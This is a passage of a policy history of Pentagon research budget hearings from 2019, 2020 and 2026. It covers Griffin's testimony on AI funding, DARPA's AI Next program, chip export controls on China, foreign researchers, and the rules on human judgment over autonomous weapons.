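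Later events in AI fit Griffin's prediction. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, the leading maker of these chips, called the controls a failure in May 2025. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had dropped from 95 to 50 percent in four years, and in October he put it at zero. Huang has a commercial interest in selling chips to China, but Huawei and other Chinese firms did gain customers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best OpenAI then offered the public.

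There is also good evidence that the controls constrained Chinese AI companies. DeepSeek had trained the underlying model on Nvidia chips slowed down to comply with the early rules, and its founder had said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Chinese companies were replacing American chips, but with fewer and generally weaker ones. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. By outside estimates, Nvidia alone had sold China about a million in 2024.

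The government itself has wavered on export controls. President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25 percent share for the United States, according to MeriTalk's *Witnesses Warn Congress Against AI Chip Sales to China*. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, objected at a House hearing in January 2026. In testimony published by the think tank FDD (2026), he likened such sales to giving China the quiet engines of American nuclear submarines.

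European companies could already build satellites in 1999, but a single Dutch company makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government has joined in the controls. China may still build its own machines in time, as Griffin would expect. But he had granted that controls work in the short term, and in April 2018 he had told both committees that speed separated winners from losers. If he was right about speed, delaying China's AI by a few years could be worth the lost sales, a possibility his statement did not consider.

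## The research budget hearings of March 2019 and March 2020

On March 28, 2019, Griffin testified to a House Armed Services subcommittee beside Bruce Jette, James Geurts and William Roper, the officials who bought weapons for the Army, Navy and Air Force. All four returned on March 11, 2020. Each hearing covered the budget request for the fiscal year starting that October, mainly its funding for "science and technology." The Pentagon uses that phrase for the early stages of research, from basic science up to technology not yet part of a weapon. It budgets for prototypes separately.

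Griffin had spent 2018 asking for more prototypes, and by 2019 funding for them was growing fast. James Langevin, the Rhode Island Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, worried that early research was losing out to prototyping.

### The two requests

Most of these figures come from Griffin's written statements, and the AI totals come from the Pentagon's own budget summaries.

| Request | Fiscal year 2020 | Fiscal year 2021 |
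|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | $14.1 billion | $14.1 billion |
| Hypersonic weapons | $2.6 billion | $3.2 billion |
| AI, across the Pentagon | $927 million | About $800 million |
| DARPA | $3.5 billion | $3.6 billion |
| Defense Innovation Unit | $164 million | $57 million |

The Pentagon planned to spend $11.2 billion on hypersonics over five years, nearly double its earlier plan. It requested about a third as much for AI as for hypersonics in the first budget and a quarter as much in the second. The gap fits what Schmidt had told the House in 2018, that hypersonics was Griffin's top priority. But spending is an imperfect guide to priorities, because missile tests are expensive and companies were already paying for much of the country's AI research. The totals also depend on what officials count as AI.

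### "We can't eat our seed corn"

Langevin put the 2020 science and technology request at $14.5 billion and said that inflation and the rising cost of scientists had been shrinking this budget for years. Meanwhile, the request for prototypes and advanced components had grown by $5.8 billion, or 27 percent. "We can't eat our seed corn," he told the witnesses, according to the House Armed Services Committee's record.

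Griffin said he could not argue with the figures. He preferred to treat research, development and testing as "a continuous stream," which was up about 9 percent. He also pointed out that many scientists could work at any stage. His reply only partly answers Langevin, since a scientist who moves to prototype work is no longer doing basic research.

Michael Waltz, a Florida Republican, listed laboratories, innovation offices and small-business programs and asked how Griffin knew what they were doing. Griffin said he wanted to correct any impression "that I know what is going on," but that his office was trying hard to find out. He also said he had recently expanded the Defense Innovation Unit's scope, authority and funding. A year later, the budget request for the unit was about a third of the previous year's, although some of the drop may reflect programs that moved elsewhere in the budget.

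Anthony Brown of Maryland asked whether the department had a written strategy setting out who did what in science and technology. Griffin said the strategy was a work in progress and that he was not preparing a single document. Congress had required one, and the department submitted it that October.

### AI Next and the "third wave"

The main AI program in Griffin's 2019 testimony was AI Next, a $2 billion DARPA campaign spread over several years. DARPA divides the history of AI into three waves:

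- In the first wave, programmers wrote down experts' rules for a computer to follow. Tax preparation software works this way.
- In the second wave, systems learned patterns from large amounts of data. This is how a program learns to pick out vehicles in aerial photographs.
- In the third wave, which DARPA hoped to create, systems would build a model of the situation in front of them, explain their conclusions and adapt to new circumstances.

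The campaign was meant to improve second-wave AI while developing a third wave. Griffin wrote that it would make AI "less brittle, more accurate, and a more reliable partner for human operators." A brittle system works well on data similar to its training data but fails on unfamiliar data. A program trained on photographs of tanks in a desert might fail to recognize them in snow. If the program could explain its results, an operator might notice that it had been relying on the sand.

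Chrissy Houlahan, a Pennsylvania Democrat and former engineer, asked how the Pentagon was drawing on universities and laboratories for AI. Griffin answered briefly at the hearing and sent a fuller reply later. He wanted new mathematics for working with sparse, incomplete and "noisy" data, and research on the brain that might suggest new designs. He expected both to make AI easier for people to understand and work with. Armed forces face the data problem because they may have only a few poor images of an enemy's newest weapon.

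DARPA was right about the weaknesses, which researchers are still working on, but its forecast of where progress would come from looks less accurate. The models that transformed AI over the next few years came mainly from companies that applied far more data and computing power to second-wave learning. These models can explain their answers in words, but their explanations do not always accurately describe how they reached those answers.

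Griffin also warned in his 2019 statement that AI, along with satellites and 5G wireless networks, would give enemies new ways into American systems. He wrote that the department had to pay attention to "the cyber vulnerabilities they create." He gave no examples for AI, but an attacker might corrupt the data a system learns from, or paint a vehicle so the system mistakes it for something else.

In the hearing, Griffin gave the more general example of a Russian cyberattack on Ukraine that had spread to the shipping company Maersk. Maersk recovered its network only because a power failure had kept one computer in Africa offline. He argued that buying microchips from trusted suppliers would not be enough, because Russian hackers were a threat everywhere even though nobody was buying Russian chips.

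### What Griffin said about AI in 2019

Elise Stefanik, by now the subcommittee's senior Republican, reminded Griffin that he had counted more than 500 AI projects the year before and asked whether he now understood them better. He had been unsure of the number in 2018, but now he said he had "no reason to disagree with it" and took it as a sign of how many uses AI might have.

Stefanik clarified that she was asking about the move to a joint approach under the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Griffin said the center would apply research that had already worked to urgent problems, from business practices to finding targets in surveillance data, while his own office would develop the tools. He said the center's existing tools had come from 60 years of work, mostly at DARPA. He added that he was not one of DARPA's experts, but that they would be at the closed session that afternoon.

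He was also reorganizing his office around the modernization priorities, with an assistant director for each. Most of them would report through other officials, but the one for AI would report directly to Griffin and his deputy, Lisa Porter, because AI was so important and cut across so many fields. In his 2020 statement, he described a new modernization organization, with its own director, that covered all the priorities, and he no longer mentioned an exception for AI.

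Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat, asked how the United States compared with its rivals. Griffin said China was ahead in some missiles, and cited the DF-26, which can reach Guam. He called it hypersonic, although analysts usually class it as a ballistic missile. He told Kim that the Chinese "are not" ahead in AI, although people often cited China's heavy spending to say they were. He said AI was "still an American province" and that the United States was spending much less than China but spending it wisely.

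Griffin was probably right that the United States led China in AI. Seven years later, Senator Elissa Slotkin estimated that China was 6 to 12 months behind. But the American lead came to depend on enormous spending by private companies, which is hard to reconcile with his description of a country that won by spending less.

### A tighter budget in 2020

Griffin skipped his opening remarks in March 2020, saying he could not improve on his written statement. The statement's cover refers to fiscal year 2020, but the hearing was about the 2021 budget. The department requested $106.6 billion for research, development and testing, which Griffin called the largest such request in over 70 years, though the science and technology share had not grown.

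Stefanik said that Congress had added nearly $2 billion to the previous science and technology request, and that the new request left that money out. For basic research alone, the department asked for about $2.3 billion, down from the about $2.6 billion Congress had provided for 2020. Langevin asked how the department could "walk away from its commitment" when Congress had created Griffin's job to focus on the long term.

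Griffin denied that it had. He said he had argued for growth, but the total defense budget was flat and there were "no bad programs" to cut. The Army's science and technology request had risen 6 percent and the Navy's 1 percent, while the Air Force's had kept up with inflation. The 4 percent cut fell on the Office of the Secretary of Defense, which included Griffin's own organization.

When Langevin said that the Air Force's basic research request had fallen by about 8 percent, Roper replied more bluntly that "the innovation voices did not win." He warned that such cuts wear away the research that future weapons depend on. The exchange appears in the House Armed Services Committee's *Reviewing Department of Defense Science and Technology Strategy, Policy, and Programs* (2021).

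AI did better than basic research. DARPA planned to invest $459 million in AI, about $50 million more than the year before. Griffin told Houlahan in a written answer that cuts elsewhere had freed money for AI, quantum science, biotechnology and 5G. One of the programs he ended was Minerva, which paid social scientists to study subjects such as China's technological rise and how people behave in wars. Houlahan asked how the Pentagon could develop policy on new threats without that kind of research. Griffin replied only that the department had made difficult choices.

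A more surprising cut was to lasers. Jim Cooper, a Tennessee Democrat, noted that the Missile Defense Agency's funding for directed energy was now zero. Griffin said the agency's program to build more powerful lasers had been "one of my personal missions," but it was expensive and would not field a weapon within a year or two. "So, we cut it," he said. The dates he gave for lasers in 2018 had depended on steady funding, and he had now cut part of that funding himself, although in his statement he still promised 300-kilowatt lasers by 2022 from another program.

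He had also become more careful with dates. When Cooper asked about a new missile interceptor, Griffin estimated that it would take ten years and said he had chosen a figure with a 75 percent chance of being met. He did not want the committee to conclude later that "Dr. Griffin's promises didn't come true."

### From "AI-Next" to "AI-Now"

Griffin's 2020 statement put more weight on getting AI into use. He wanted to move from "AI-Next" to "AI-Now" by working with the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center and the armed services. He gave two examples, neither of which involves a machine deciding to use force. DARPA software that detects faked images and video was being added to the center's shared platform, and a program to predict when Army aircraft would need maintenance was in operational testing.

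The statement also contained his first substantial discussion of ethics and autonomy in these hearings. In February 2020 the Pentagon had adopted five principles, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means, among other things, that people can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Griffin promised "rigorous testing" of autonomous systems under realistic conditions to keep them consistent with the principles, confirm that the systems worked and find "undesirable or unanticipated behaviors."

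In the same passage, he looked forward to swarms of different kinds of robots that would "overwhelm future adversaries." He did not say when a person would have to approve an attack. Testing cannot settle which decisions a swarm's designers should leave to people, though it can show whether the swarm does what they intended.

At both hearings, Langevin complained that policy lagged behind technology. In 2019 he said that the country had to think through how to use AI "effectively and ethically," and Griffin responded by describing his work with military planners and a plan to put a laser on a ship. When Langevin asked again in 2020, Griffin said he could not answer that day. Langevin replied, "This doesn't seem to be rocket science." Griffin said he agreed with the aim but wanted to give a detailed question proper attention.

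In his written answer, he said his office would first draw up technology plans, then work with military staffs on the related policy and training. It would also give troops early prototypes so that they could refine how to use them. He said new technology had to comply with American and international law. Early trials could reveal practical problems, but policy still came after the technology plans, which was close to what Langevin had complained about.

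Nobody asked Griffin about AI in 2020. Members spent more time on 5G, quantum science and Chinese spying. The written answers, though, cast some doubt on his confidence of the year before. Cooper had asked for a list of fields in which American companies did not lead the world, and Geurts included AI and autonomous systems among the technologies with "world-class expertise" abroad.

### Foreign researchers

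In 2019, Rick Larsen asked whether Griffin's objection to export controls applied to people as well as products. "It applies equally to people, sir," Griffin said. He wanted strict protection for the smallest possible areas of research and aggressive punishment for those who stole from them, but he did not want to cut off foreign students. Larsen agreed, and said that theirs might not be the majority opinion. Griffin sounded very different from nine months earlier, when he had compared Chinese students with Soviet ones.

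The discussion was more heated in 2020. That January, federal agents had arrested the head of Harvard's chemistry department, who had received Pentagon research money, for lying about his ties to a Chinese recruitment program. Stefanik asked what the Pentagon was doing about such cases. Griffin said the cases showed that the system was working, and began listing immigrants' achievements. He said that immigrants or their children headed 45 percent of Fortune 500 companies, though he had written in his prepared statement that they founded 45 percent. Stefanik cut him off, saying that she knew the value of immigrants but that this was taxpayers' money.

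Larsen sided with Griffin, noting that Harvard's chemistry department was one among many, but he also asked for objective evidence that the Pentagon's safeguards worked. Griffin later wrote that the department had only preliminary results and that the COVID-19 pandemic was delaying the analysis. Waltz asked whether Griffin would support barring Pentagon money from universities that employed members of Chinese talent programs. Griffin would not commit to legislation, and his statement described a narrower rule that would deny grants to the members themselves. A jury convicted the Harvard chemist in 2021 of making false statements and tax offenses, but prosecutors had not charged him with spying.

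### The AI hearings without Griffin

Griffin did not testify at the committees' separate hearings on AI. Porter testified to the House subcommittee in December 2018, when Stefanik chaired it. Stefanik later recalled Porter's view that 40 years of Pentagon funding for basic AI research was the main reason the United States still had a slight lead over China. That view supports Langevin's case for early research better than it supports Griffin's budgets. In March 2019, about two weeks before Griffin's budget hearing, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the AI center's director, testified to the Senate.

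Griffin and Porter resigned together and left on July 10, 2020, for what they described as a private-sector opportunity. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, took over as acting under secretary.

### The same post in May 2026

Senator Joni Ernst, who had chaired Griffin's April 2018 hearing, also chaired the hearing on May 19, 2026, when Emil Michael, who held Griffin's old post, testified about the research budget. Michael had cut an inherited list of 14 priority technologies to six, the first of which was "applied artificial intelligence." The department wanted to raise funding for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group from $225 million to about $55 billion in a year. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026) records the hearing.

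Ernst asked whether the rules were keeping up, meaning Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It does not require a person to approve every attack, but senior officials must review some autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Since 2023 the under secretary for research and engineering has been one of the officials who approve development. The directive was in force throughout Griffin's time in office, but no member asked him about it at either budget hearing.

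Michael told Ernst that the directive "absolutely needs updating," but did not say whether a formal review had begun. He wanted autonomous systems to find and destroy mines, and interceptors in space that could hit a Chinese missile within 90 seconds of launch, which would leave little time for a person to approve each shot. He said the rules should allow for different levels of risk and change more often, while staying consistent with American values.

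Slotkin, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, had introduced a bill to keep a human involved in life-and-death decisions, including any decision to launch nuclear weapons. She and Gary Peters also questioned the Pentagon's decision to label the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk. Michael said Anthropic's contract prohibited uses such as weapons development and battlefield management, while seven other companies had accepted all lawful uses. Peters said those restrictions had not been public and got Michael to promise to try to show him the contract. Slotkin said a private company should not decide the rules for military AI, and that setting limits was part of Congress's job.
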